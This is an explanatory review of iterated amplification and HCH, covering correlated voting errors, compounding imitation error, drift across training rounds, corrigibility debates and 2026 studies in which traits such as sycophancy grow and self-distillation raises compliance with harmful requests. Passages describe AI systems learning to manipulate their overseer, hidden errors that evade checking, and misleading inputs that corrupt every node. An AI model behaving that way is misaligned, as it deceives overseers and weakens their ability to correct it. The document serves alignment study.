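The arithmetic of voting assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. If they always do, three votes are worth no more than one. Even a small amount of sharing matters. Suppose that a tenth of a node's failures come from questions that every copy gets wrong, and the rest are independent:

| Who answers at each node | Node fails | 364-node tree fails |
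|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 97% |
| Three copies, all errors independent | 0.03% | 10% |
| Three copies, a tenth of errors shared | 0.12% | 36% |
| Unlimited copies, a tenth of errors shared | 0.1% | 31% |
| Any number of copies, all errors shared | 1% | 97% |

A common way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent votes a group is worth. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, a group of n is worth

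n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent voters can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones (*Odds Law*, 2026). *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. The paper reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, doesn't solve the problem.

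Measured correlations can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models make rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Almost no correlation remained once the model's average error on each question was subtracted. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces random error but not the model's average error on a question.

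Using different models helps, but their errors are still correlated. In the same experiment the correlation was 0.591, which would make any number of them worth at most 1.7 independent estimates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found it worth about two independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

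The Towers of Hanoi model's errors looked much more independent. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the number of these moves by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. They warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

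The questions in a deliberation tree include mechanical steps like these, but also estimates and value judgements, where shared errors seem much more likely. Even perfect imitation wouldn't prevent these errors, because every Hugh who votes has the same blind spots. Replacing him with a varied team would probably help, but different voters can still make the same tempting mistake, as in the case of Colombian law.

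*Odds Law* proves that a majority vote among correlated copies still converges on the truth if each copy remains more likely to be right than wrong on every question. The correlation then only makes the vote less efficient. The lasting damage comes from questions that each copy is more likely to get wrong, because voting makes errors on them more likely. If each copy fails 60 per cent of the time on some question, a majority of three fails about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of a large enough group fails nearly always.

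A group can also require more than a majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then used it to choose how many votes an answer should need. The best number depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad answer or reject a good one. A tree could require unanimity and return a blank whenever its copies disagreed. That would make it safer but less useful, and it would still accept any mistake that all the copies made.

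### Inputs that corrupt a node every time

Christiano treats questions on which a node reliably fails as a separate problem. Reliability amplification deals with an agent that fails occasionally, whatever the input, while security amplification aims to make it harder to find an input on which the agent fails badly. He prefers to measure security by how hard such inputs are to find rather than how common they are, because an adversary won't choose inputs at random.

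Suppose a letter to the transit authority contains a passage so misleading that any Hugh who reads it recommends the second design. If three Hughs read the letter and vote, all three recommend that design. If Hugh at the root quotes the passage in his subquestions, and his helpers quote it in theirs, it can reach all 364 nodes. The passage can also enter at the lowest level, where a helper quotes it in an answer. The Hugh above reads it and quotes it in turn, and after five such steps it reaches the root. The final answer is then wrong, although only six nodes have failed.

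The formula for independent failures does not apply to this case. Even if a node failed on only one in a trillion ordinary questions, the tree would still fail whenever somebody sent that letter.

Christiano suggested a strict form of his limit on what each human reads. One node might see a single word, while another sees an abstract question, such as whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and asks helpers about the parts. The nodes would also vary their wording at random, so that an attacker couldn't predict exactly what any of them would read. If this worked, an input that always caused a failure would cause one only occasionally, and voting could reduce the remaining failures.

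He was hopeful about this but later decided that it couldn't work by itself. One difficulty is that a tree can carry out a harmful computation described in its input without any node reading anything harmful. Splitting questions more finely also adds nodes, each with some chance of a random failure, so greater security can reduce reliability.

### Long chains of imitated steps

The analysis so far assumes that each node has the same failure rate whatever the others do. But an imitator is most reliable in situations like those it was trained on, and a mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. For example, a driver who has learned only from good drivers has never seen how to get back onto the road after leaving it.

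Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the sequence's length. Suppose an imitator has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step of a sequence of length H, as long as it has made none before. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then roughly εH²/2 while ε is small. In a chain of 364 steps with ε at 0.1 per cent, about 59 steps go wrong on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.36.

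A tree is much less exposed to this than a chain. In a chain of 364 steps, the average step has about 180 steps after it. In the 364-node tree, a bad answer can affect only the nodes above it on the path to the root, and there are about 4.5 of these on average. A bad question can affect the nodes below it, which also number about 4.5 on average, although a bad question from the root can affect all the other nodes. This advantage disappears if nodes work in sequence, each relying on the answers before it.

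Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that even in a chain, the loss need not grow with length. Their result requires the following:

1. Some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly.
2. The student is the one with the lowest log loss on complete demonstrations by the teacher.
3. The student uses the same parameters at every step, so that a longer sequence doesn't give it more to learn.
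4. The total reward for a sequence stays between 0 and a fixed number R, however long the sequence is.
5. The teacher always does the same thing in the same situation.

If the student is one of N possible models, and n is the number of complete demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

8R log(2N/δ) / n

The length H doesn't appear. The proof counts a sequence as a total loss if the student departs from the teacher anywhere in it, so how badly the student does afterwards doesn't matter. The probability of a departure is also the same whether one follows the student's sequence or the teacher's, which removes the penalty for ending up in unfamiliar situations.

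When the teacher's behaviour varies, the shortfall still need not grow with length, but it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. If rewards accumulate at every step, so that R grows with H, the shortfall can again grow with length. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer sequences didn't widen the gap between student and teacher.

A deliberation tree can meet some of these conditions. The reward has a fixed range if only the final answer counts, and the nodes share parameters if the same model answers at every node. But the range becomes enormous if one possible answer is a catastrophe. Hugh also varies from day to day, so the slower rate applies.

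The number n understates the human work required because it counts complete demonstrations, and each demonstration of the 364-node tree takes 364 human answers. Under the theorem, larger trees do not need more demonstrations to reach a given accuracy, but the number of human answers still grows in proportion to the number of nodes. This is better than growth with the square of that number, but nobody could demonstrate even one tree of 1.1 billion nodes. The theorem also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the training questions, so its guarantee does not cover the letter to the transit authority.

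The first condition is the most doubtful. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied students that can't match their teacher, and found that the dependence on length returns. They use squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities, applied here to whole sequences. In some cases, the best available student is within ε² of the teacher, but training on log loss selects one whose distance is of the order of ε²H, up to a ceiling.

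Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that adds up a separate loss for each step produces a student whose error is larger than the best student's by a factor proportional to H. A different method avoids this in principle but is impractical to run. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for one simple class of models no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with length. The problem need not arise if the best student is also close to the teacher in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure, but that divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small.

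These are worst cases, and typical ones may be milder, but they show a difficult choice in building an imitation of HCH. A student that imitates one human with some helpers has a fairly modest teacher to match, but designers must run it at every node, which makes the sequence long. A student that replaces the whole tree answers in one short pass, but is much more likely to face a capacity gap.

### Mistakes passed up a tree of summaries

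*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a real tree that OpenAI built to summarise novels. OpenAI divided each book into about 200 passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarise each one. The same model then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book, usually three levels above the passages. OpenAI trained the model on human demonstrations and on human comparisons of its summaries.

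People who had read the books gave over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries six out of seven, a score human summaries also sometimes received. On average, however, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than for any of the separate summarising tasks, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level.

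The training method probably contributed, because people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. A faithful summary of a mistaken summary could therefore get full marks. Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let people consult the book when the summaries looked contradictory, but their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at once.

They also noticed the effect that worried Ross and Bagnell. A model at a higher level had learned from summaries that other models wrote, but now had to read its own. Further training on the passages tended to improve ratings one level up, though nobody measured by how much. Training on the entire tree worked no better than training on its first small branch.

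Voting among copies of the model could not fix some of the failures. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the model took this for a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance, but the node didn't have that text, and another copy in its place wouldn't have had it either. Resentment between two characters might also build up through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. The final summary would then miss a main theme of the book even if every node did its job well.

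The models were far weaker than today's, and the project measured the quality of summaries, not their safety. But errors still accumulated, even though the tree had only a few hundred nodes and split the task in a simple, fixed way. A tree of humans who had to work out how to split a new question would have more ways to lose something important.

### A student more reliable than its overseer

Training a student on a faulty tree doesn't necessarily pass on all of the tree's faults. Richard Möhn, an AI alignment researcher with funding from Christiano, tested this using the 2018 code by Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) had introduced the system behind that code as a very early idea, tried only on toy algorithmic tasks. Möhn made the overseer fail on purpose and measured whether training raised or lowered the failure rate.

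In his first experiments, a tiny model trained on easy tasks learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it. He found this encouraging. He said his other results either confirmed what he already understood or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments.

A likely explanation is that random failures form no pattern. If the overseer gets a kind of question right 99 times in 100 and its mistakes vary, the right answer is the most likely one, and a student that always gives its most likely answer won't repeat the mistakes. A student that samples from the probabilities it has learned would repeat them about as often as the overseer made them. If the overseer makes the same mistake every time, the mistake is part of the pattern, and log loss rewards the student for learning it.

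Möhn mainly wanted to know whether a version trained on rewards would need explicit reliability amplification. Christiano had argued that training on rewards already provides some. An overseer that fails 1 per cent of the time changes the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so the model should still avoid clearly bad actions. Möhn reported only on the first experiments, which didn't use rewards, before leaving alignment research in 2020.

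## How errors add up across rounds of training

The model that comes out of one round helps to produce the training data for the next, so its faults can outlive it. The case for trusting the last model in the series is an argument by induction:

1. M(1), trained to imitate Hugh working alone, is aligned.
2. If M(n) is aligned, then so is Amp(M(n)), which is Hugh with copies of M(n) to help him.
3. If Amp(M(n)) is aligned, then so is M(n+1), the model trained to imitate it.
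4. Therefore every model in the series is aligned.

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra describes the second and third premises as necessary but probably not sufficient. Christiano adds that amplification has to keep producing overseers smart enough to train the next student safely. He expects one of the two steps to contain almost all the difficulty.

Induction suits a property that a model either has or lacks. If each model is only nearly as well-intentioned as the one before, the last may be much less well-intentioned than the first. Small risks also add up over many rounds. If each round has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that it is preserved throughout is 99 per cent for ten rounds but only 37 per cent for a thousand. Designers could give the overseer less new behaviour to check in each round, but they would then need more rounds.

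### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) objected that a system is aligned only on certain tasks and at certain levels of power. For example, a spam filter is harmless as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Armstrong thinks even humans aren't unconditionally aligned with themselves, since circumstances can push them to act against their own interests.

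Let T(n) be the tasks that M(n) works on and P(n) the actions open to it. Armstrong accepts that some training process could probably guarantee the following:

If M(n) is aligned on T(n) using P(n), then M(n+1) is aligned on T(n) using P(n).

But M(n+1) will work on the harder tasks T(n+1) with the wider powers P(n+1), and the guarantee doesn't cover those. A reader of a later exchange between Armstrong and Christiano gave an example. Suppose nothing in a system's goals limits its energy use, and each round multiplies its consumption by ten, starting from one watt. Nobody would notice the fault in the first few rounds, but after ten rounds the system would use ten gigawatts.

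Imitation partly answers this objection. M(n+1) doesn't have to infer how to use its new powers from the behaviour of M(n), which lacked them, because its training data show Hugh and his helpers doing the harder tasks. The helpers also get only subquestions, which should be like the ones they learned to answer. But answering the same subquestion can give a helper more power in a later round. For example, a helper that summarises a report on bus routes can do much more harm if Hugh is redesigning the city than if he is choosing a timetable.

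Armstrong worries about this kind of influence. Hugh can't take in all the information a strong system has, so he depends on helpers to summarise it and to predict the results of each plan. The wording of a summary can push him towards almost any decision, even if every sentence in it is true. If the helpers are all copies of one model with one bias, they will all push him the same way, even without coordinating.

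Christiano's answer was to strengthen the property used in the induction. He defined an aligned system as one that takes no unaligned actions and also judges the next system's decisions in a way that preserves alignment. The next system must be ready to judge its own successor in the same way. Armstrong agreed that such a property could pass from round to round, but he found it far less intuitive than plain good behaviour and expected most attempts to define it to fail. The property might not carry over, might be too narrow to make the final system safe, or might already contain a full account of human values, in which case the induction would add nothing. The remaining possibility was a property that carried over and gave a friendly result, but needed only a round or two to do it.

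### Drift that corrects itself

Christiano calls this property corrigibility. His *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word very broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. He thinks a model could learn this without an accurate picture of human values, because it takes little insight to predict that people dislike being deceived, or that someone who presses an off switch expects the machine to stop.

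An ordinary agent with slightly wrong goals would prefer successors that share those goals, so the error would persist or grow. A corrigible agent would prefer successors that share the overseer's goals, even if its own understanding of those goals is slightly wrong, because it knows the overseer would want that understanding to improve. Christiano therefore expects small errors to shrink over the rounds. He compares such systems to someone "walking along the bottom of a ravine" rather than a balance beam. He calls this picture a simplification, and a large enough error could still take a system out of the ravine.

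How much errors add up depends heavily on whether anyone can see them. Suppose that each round of training adds one unit of drift, and that before each round Hugh and his helpers remove half of any drift they can see. Visible drift then never exceeds two units, however many rounds there are, while drift they can't see reaches 20 units after 20 rounds.

A critic of the scheme argued that errors could accumulate even if the humans made no mistakes and voting among copies worked as intended. Voting will almost certainly remove an error that an aligned overseer can recognise, but distillation copies unrecognised errors into the next model. Thousands of copies of that model then repeat them in the answers used to train the next student. Voting keeps each model close to the average of its copies, but that average can drift over successive rounds. The critic expected hidden errors because the student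 sees only what Hugh did, not the memories and reasons behind it. The student therefore learns an approximation of corrigible behaviour, and the next student learns an approximation of that.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a similar argument about engineering in general. Its example is a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake, but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake will soon reveal leaks and drag, which the builder can fix. Most of the remaining work is to predict how the ocean differs from the lake, and more lake tests don't help with that. The essay also argues that the easiest way to fix a fault in a trained model is to train against known examples of it, which removes the behaviour but may leave the cause in place and destroy the evidence. It concludes that corrigibility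 developed by testing and patching is almost certain to fail once the AI has done a lot of its own research and thinking.

That conclusion depends on its author's judgement about how many faults could pass every test, and nobody can count those. Unlike the ship, the training loop has an overseer that gets stronger in each round and may recognise errors that earlier overseers missed, which supports Christiano's argument. But the stronger overseer can catch an error only if it doesn't share it, and much of its strength comes from copies of the model that has the error.

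In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His own list of possible fatal obstacles included errors that are "amplified by amplification". A commenter objected that alignment depends on decisions in extreme situations, which are hard to test, so even the first round might fail to preserve it. Christiano replied that his main concern was whether the system would stay corrigible in such situations. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, but was far from certain. He was even less confident that training could prevent catastrophic failures in situations unlike those it had covered.

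### Selection that nobody intended

Errors can also grow because Hugh prefers them. Armstrong imagines that Hugh asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops when he sees one he likes. The next model learns to produce plans of that kind straight away. Hugh again picks the ones he likes, and Armstrong thinks that after a few more rounds the model will be extremely good at manipulating him.

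So few rounds might be enough because the effect of selection compounds. Suppose that Hugh always takes the most appealing of ten plans, and that distillation is perfect. A typical plan from the next model is then as appealing as the most appealing of ten from the original. After two rounds it is as appealing as the top plan out of 100, and after four as the top plan out of 10,000, though Hugh never looks at more than ten at once. This is how the system is supposed to improve, if the most appealing plans are also the best ones. But if some plans are appealing because they mislead him, four rounds select for those as strongly as a search through 10,000 plans would, even though the training loss was imitation throughout.

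Hugh could also cause trouble on purpose. He might trust himself with the current model but not trust whoever will work with a much more powerful one. He could then, perhaps for good reasons, use his helpers to work out how to steer that person's decisions. The next student would learn to manipulate people by imitating him.

Armstrong thought people could patch both of these cases, but he expected to find more if he kept looking. He argued that without a clear destination, the rounds amount to a random walk through possible minds. He was more hopeful about stopping early. He could imagine that a human helped by the round-ten model would be better than he was at working out what people value, and would then use the answer to build a safe AI in some other way.

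### How fast failures multiply

Suppose that M(1) fails on 0.1 per cent of questions. In each later round, every answer relies on four calls to the previous model, one bad call is enough to spoil the answer, and the round itself adds a new 0.1 per cent chance of failure. If f(n) is the failure rate of M(n), then

f(n+1) = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − f(n))⁴

As long as failures are rare, each round of training roughly quadruples the failure rate. The rate reaches 29 per cent by round five and 74 per cent by round six. The round-five rate is the same as for a tree of 341 nodes that fail independently, because the model has by then learned to imitate that tree.

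Now suppose three copies vote on each call. If they fail independently, the vote goes wrong with probability v = 3f² − 2f³, which replaces f(n) in the formula. The last two columns show the results if M(1) starts out much worse.

| Round | No voting | Voting | Voting, M(1) fails 5% | Voting, M(1) fails 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
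| 4 | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 6 | 74% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 51% |

With voting, each round's failure rate is roughly 0.1 per cent plus twelve times the square of the previous round's. Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so a low failure rate stays low and a moderate one falls. But if the rate starts above about 8 per cent by this approximation, or about 9 per cent by the full formula, it grows from round to round despite voting.

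Shared errors weaken this protection. If a tenth of failures come from questions that every copy gets wrong, the failure rate settles at about 0.17 per cent, which is still low. But voting does not remove shared failures, and each answer has four chances to inherit one, so the failure rate grows from round to round if more than a quarter of failures are shared. If half are shared, the rate roughly doubles each round and reaches about 3 per cent by round five. Distillation may raise the shared proportion, since it tends to remove random mistakes and keep systematic ones.

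Hugh can provide the same kind of protection by catching bad answers himself. With four calls per answer and no voting, he has to catch more than three-quarters of them to stop failures from multiplying, and he won't catch the hidden errors that worry the critics.

### The loop on puzzles with known answers

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran the training loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model was given a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to compute where a given item would end up after the rule was applied up to 63 times. The algorithm that stood in for Hugh could look up the result of a single step, but for anything longer it could only halve the problem. To find an item's position after 40 steps, it queried the model for the position after 20 steps, then for where an item in that position would be after another 20. The other four puzzles were evaluating a chain of definitions,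 adding up the values of a function over every input that fits a pattern, finding the shortest path through a network, and working out which group a point belongs to.

The model began with small puzzles, which got larger whenever it could predict at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data. It learned all five tasks without being given the correct answers to the full puzzles. At worst, it learned modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The hand-coded algorithm had to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers.

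The results show the recurrence on a small scale. The student was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on puzzles of a given depth than the student was on puzzles one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from the student to solve each puzzle.

The errors nevertheless stayed under control, probably because the model kept practising easy puzzles along with hard ones and the algorithm in Hugh's place never made a mistake. Once the model got the easy answers right, it could use them to solve harder puzzles. The algorithm also caught some of the model's errors. In the shortest-path puzzle, if the model suggested a next point that wasn't connected to the current one, the algorithm returned a question mark instead of an answer.

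OpenAI said at the time that it had put off using a real human because that would introduce complications. Christiano and colleagues were clear that the experiments didn't show whether people can break down real problems, or whether a model could learn their messy ways of doing it. Every puzzle also had a correct answer that the researchers could check against, unlike the tasks they designed the method for. The experiments are good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success, but they provide very little evidence about alignment, because these models could only go wrong by getting a puzzle wrong.

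As a harder test, a commenter on Christiano's prize proposed changing AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, so that the judge of who has won relied on the network's advice, and checking whether training became unstable. AlphaZero normally decides the winner by a fixed calculation that the network can't affect, whereas Hugh's judgement depends on what his helpers tell him.

### Traits that fade or persist

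Two studies from 2026 tested what happens to a model's character, rather than its accuracy, when it learns repeatedly from its own outputs. One was *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers planted a trait in a language model, trained a second model on its outputs, trained a third on the second's outputs, and so on. They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, a tendency to give harmful advice, and a mystical, gushing tone they called "bliss".

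A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each trait from 1 to 100 based on answers to 12 questions. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if it scored at least 15 points higher in the fourth generation or later than in the model where they had planted it.

In the first set of experiments, the models learned to reproduce their predecessors' answers to people asking for advice. Each generation started from the original model's weights, so the trait could pass on only through the text. The trait mostly faded or stayed about the same. With enough training examples, it could persist for at least 20 generations without getting stronger.

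The exceptions depended on small details of the setup and on chance. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and trained each generation on 30 or 40. When they planted it with 26, it almost vanished by the sixth generation. They also repeated the run ten times from the same planted model, changing only the random choices made in later training. The growth never recurred for superstitious optimism, but it did in five of ten runs for sycophancy. When they planted the trait afresh as well, none of the repeats reproduced the original increase.

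A second set of experiments used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate on a small scale how models learn from web pages that other models wrote. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. In the clearest cases, each generation had learned from just 30 documents, and with 50 the trait persisted or faded. Amplification also tended to ruin the model's writing. For example, one model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by writing little except lucky emojis.

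Preference training gave a very different result. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each generation continued from its predecessor's weights, the trait grew reliably across a wide range of settings and in some runs reached an extreme. The writing stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When each generation restarted from the original weights, the trait grew in only one configuration, and it stopped growing there after the second generation.

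Roe and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the training. A fresh model that imitates its predecessor imperfectly copies a fixed target, while repeated preference training moves the model further from the original in every generation. The researchers think providers who keep updating a model on users' preferences should watch for traits that people rate highly but shouldn't, such as excessive agreement. Their models and datasets were small, and they don't know whether the findings hold for the training of leading models.

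### Harmless cues and harmful answers

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that behaved safely and planted nothing in them. They used self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request with a short extra cue, and training moves the student's predictions, made from the request alone, towards the teacher's. The updated model then takes both roles for the next step.

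The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the model initially refused or answered safely. One cue was the word "Excellent" and another was the sentence "I like Owls". Adding either cue to the prompt did not make the original models more likely to help with harmful requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured how often the trained models complied with 440 other unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

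When the teacher wrote the training answers and the cue was "Excellent", compliance rose from 31 to 97 per cent in Qwen3 14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, and from 26 to 94 per cent in Phi-4 14B. When the student wrote the answers, compliance with the same cue rose less, to around 50 per cent. A control cue that told the model not to help left compliance about the same or lowered it. The models kept their ability to do mathematics and follow instructions, so a test of general performance wouldn't have revealed the change.

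The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with feedback from a simulated user instructed to accept refusals. This user praised the model for refusing at the start, yet compliance in Qwen3 14B still rose as high as 64 per cent. The effect was stronger in larger models. The smallest Qwen3 model became slightly safer, while compliance in the largest, with 32 billion parameters, rose by 64 percentage points.

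Abdel Sadek and colleagues took their headline figures from the stage of training at which compliance was highest on a separate set of questions, after excluding models that produced nonsense more than 5 per cent of the time. With enough training, the models did degenerate into nonsense. Because the figures describe the worst stage, the study is a good test of whether harm can develop but a poor guide to how bad a typical run would be.

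The kind of request mattered too. In early trials, randomly chosen harmless requests had no such effect, but the researchers could cause misalignment with harmless requests they had selected for the purpose. Mixing random harmless requests in with the harmful ones did not help prevent misalignment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training then magnifies the change. The models moved away from their original behaviour mostly at the start of their answers. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects those same words, so a small shift there could turn a refusal into compliance. The researchers leave a fuller investigation of this hypothesis to later work.

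### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Roe and colleagues, imitation | Roe and colleagues, preference training | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fresh each round | Continued or fresh | Continued |
| Training target | The previous model's text | The latest model's responses over the original's | The model's own predictions with a cue |
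| Prompts | Requests for advice, or openings of documents | Requests for advice | 20 harmful requests |
| Trait at the start | Planted | Planted | None planted; the model refuses |
| Usual result | Fades or persists | Grows if the weights continue | Compliance grows with the harmless cues |

No experiment has varied these features one at a time across both designs, so any explanation of the disagreement is an inference. Most plausibly, a trait grows when every round of training moves the model in the same direction and the model keeps each change. Preference training moves the model away from the original, and the cue moves it towards whatever it would say after reading the cue. Plain imitation doesn't move the model in a consistent direction like this, and starting each round from fresh weights discards whatever the last round changed, except what shows in the text.

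Carrying weights over between rounds can't be the whole explanation, because the weights were also carried over in the self-distillation experiments, where random harmless requests had no effect. The type of behaviour probably matters as well, since a refusal may depend on a few words at the start of an answer, while a mystical tone runs through all of it. The studies also defined a round differently. Roe and colleagues trained each generation on a whole dataset, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated the model after every answer. Repeating the self-distillation experiment with fresh weights each round would help to separate these causes.

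Neither study tested the training loop for HCH. In both, the teacher was a model of about the same ability as the student, and nobody split a question into parts. In every round of the HCH loop, Hugh writes or approves the final answer in each training example. This could correct drift, since he applies the same standards each time. But if he has a bias, he could also push the model in the same direction every round, much like the cue. And in the practical version of the loop, a trained predictor does most of Hugh's work, so the student learns his standards mostly from an imitation of him.

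Planted traits tend to fade, which is only partly good news for the scheme. If each imitation kept 90 per cent of a trait, only about 35 per cent would remain after ten rounds, and this would apply to caution or honesty as much as to misanthropy. Hugh would have to renew, in each round, any good trait that the student has only because it copied its teacher.

The 2018 system continued training the same weights throughout. Restarting each student from the same initial weights removed nearly all the growth in the preference experiments, so it would be a sensible precaution, though training would take more compute. Restarting would not remove an error in the teacher's answers, because a fresh student learns from those answers too.

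## What one model keeps of a group's deliberation

Several research teams have trained a single model on a group's discussions, which is the closest existing analogue to distilling a deliberation tree. The teachers in these experiments are language models, not humans, and they usually discuss one question together instead of each answering a different part of it. The experiments can therefore show how much of a group's way of working survives in one model, but not whether the intentions of human teachers would survive.

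A student can learn from the group's final answers, from its whole discussion, or from examples of how to split a question and call helpers. The choice affects what an overseer can inspect once the student is in use:

| Training material | What runs when someone asks a question | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | One model | The answer |
| Whole discussions | One model that writes out its reasoning | The answer and one line of reasoning |
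| Splitting and calling | A main model and its helpers | Every subquestion, every helper's answer and how the main model combined them |

Christiano's training loop uses final answers, so it leaves the least to inspect.

### Training on answers alone

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, tested training on bare answers before trying anything more elaborate. They trained five small models on the correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The answers came from the benchmark, so in effect the teacher never made a mistake, but four of the five models got worse at new problems of the same kind, losing between 4 and 12 percentage points. Training on answers to medical exam questions worked better, raising all five models' scores on such questions by 3 to 8 points.

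Luo and colleagues think that the models learned shallow links between questions and answers, which help with medical facts but not with multi-step arithmetic. The models may also have stopped writing out their working, since their training examples contained only results. Christiano's 2018 system did learn multi-step puzzles from answers alone, but it trained on easy puzzles first and generated new examples throughout. *AgentArk*'s result is still a warning that a student model can learn from a teacher's correct answers without learning the method behind them.

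### Training on the discussion

In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues had five copies of a large model answer each question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, for up to three rounds. Another model checked the final answers against an answer key, and the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. They favoured cases where a copy had fixed a mistake after criticism. This left about 342,000 questions and two million pieces of reasoning.

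Some student models imitated this reasoning directly, and others learned from several different solutions to each question. A third set learned by reinforcement, with a separate model scoring each step of their reasoning. The scoring model was trained to give higher scores to steps consistent with the deliberating group's consensus.

Across 120 experiments, distillation improved a single model's accuracy by 4.8 per cent on average, which left it slightly less accurate than the full group. The gains varied widely. When students learned GSM8K from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, step-by-step scoring improved four of the five students by less than two points and the fifth, Gemma 7B, by about twelve. Direct imitation of the reasoning made two of the five worse. Step-by-step scoring, which rewarded students for steps the group would agree with, was therefore the most consistent method. This is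 a difficulty for HCH, because the argument for its safety depends on imitation rather than rewards.

When Luo and colleagues increased the group from five copies to ten and then twenty, a student model with 8 billion parameters improved modestly, but one with 0.6 billion gained nothing and sometimes got worse. They attribute this to the smaller model's limited capacity. The capacity gap between HCH and a student trained to imitate it would be much larger.

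In principle, one model can sometimes replace a group without any loss. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) gives three conditions under which a group can be rewritten as a single agent that gives every answer with the same probability as the group does. The agents' exchanges can be put in order without losing information, all the agents share one history and keep nothing private, and they all use the same underlying model. A tree of Hughs has the same person at every node, but it fails the second condition because each Hugh sees only his own question and does work that the others never see. A single agent that saw everything would lose this separation, which Christiano wanted as protection against harmful inputs.

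### What 88 per cent means

In *SMAGDi*, Aluru, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained a student model that splits questions itself. The student's teacher was a group of five agents in the roles of lawyer, scientist, mathematician, ethicist and historian. The agents debated for up to three rounds. If they still disagreed, they voted, and agents that had done well on training questions got more weight. The researchers recorded each debate as a graph that labelled each response as correct or incorrect and linked it to the responses that had influenced it.

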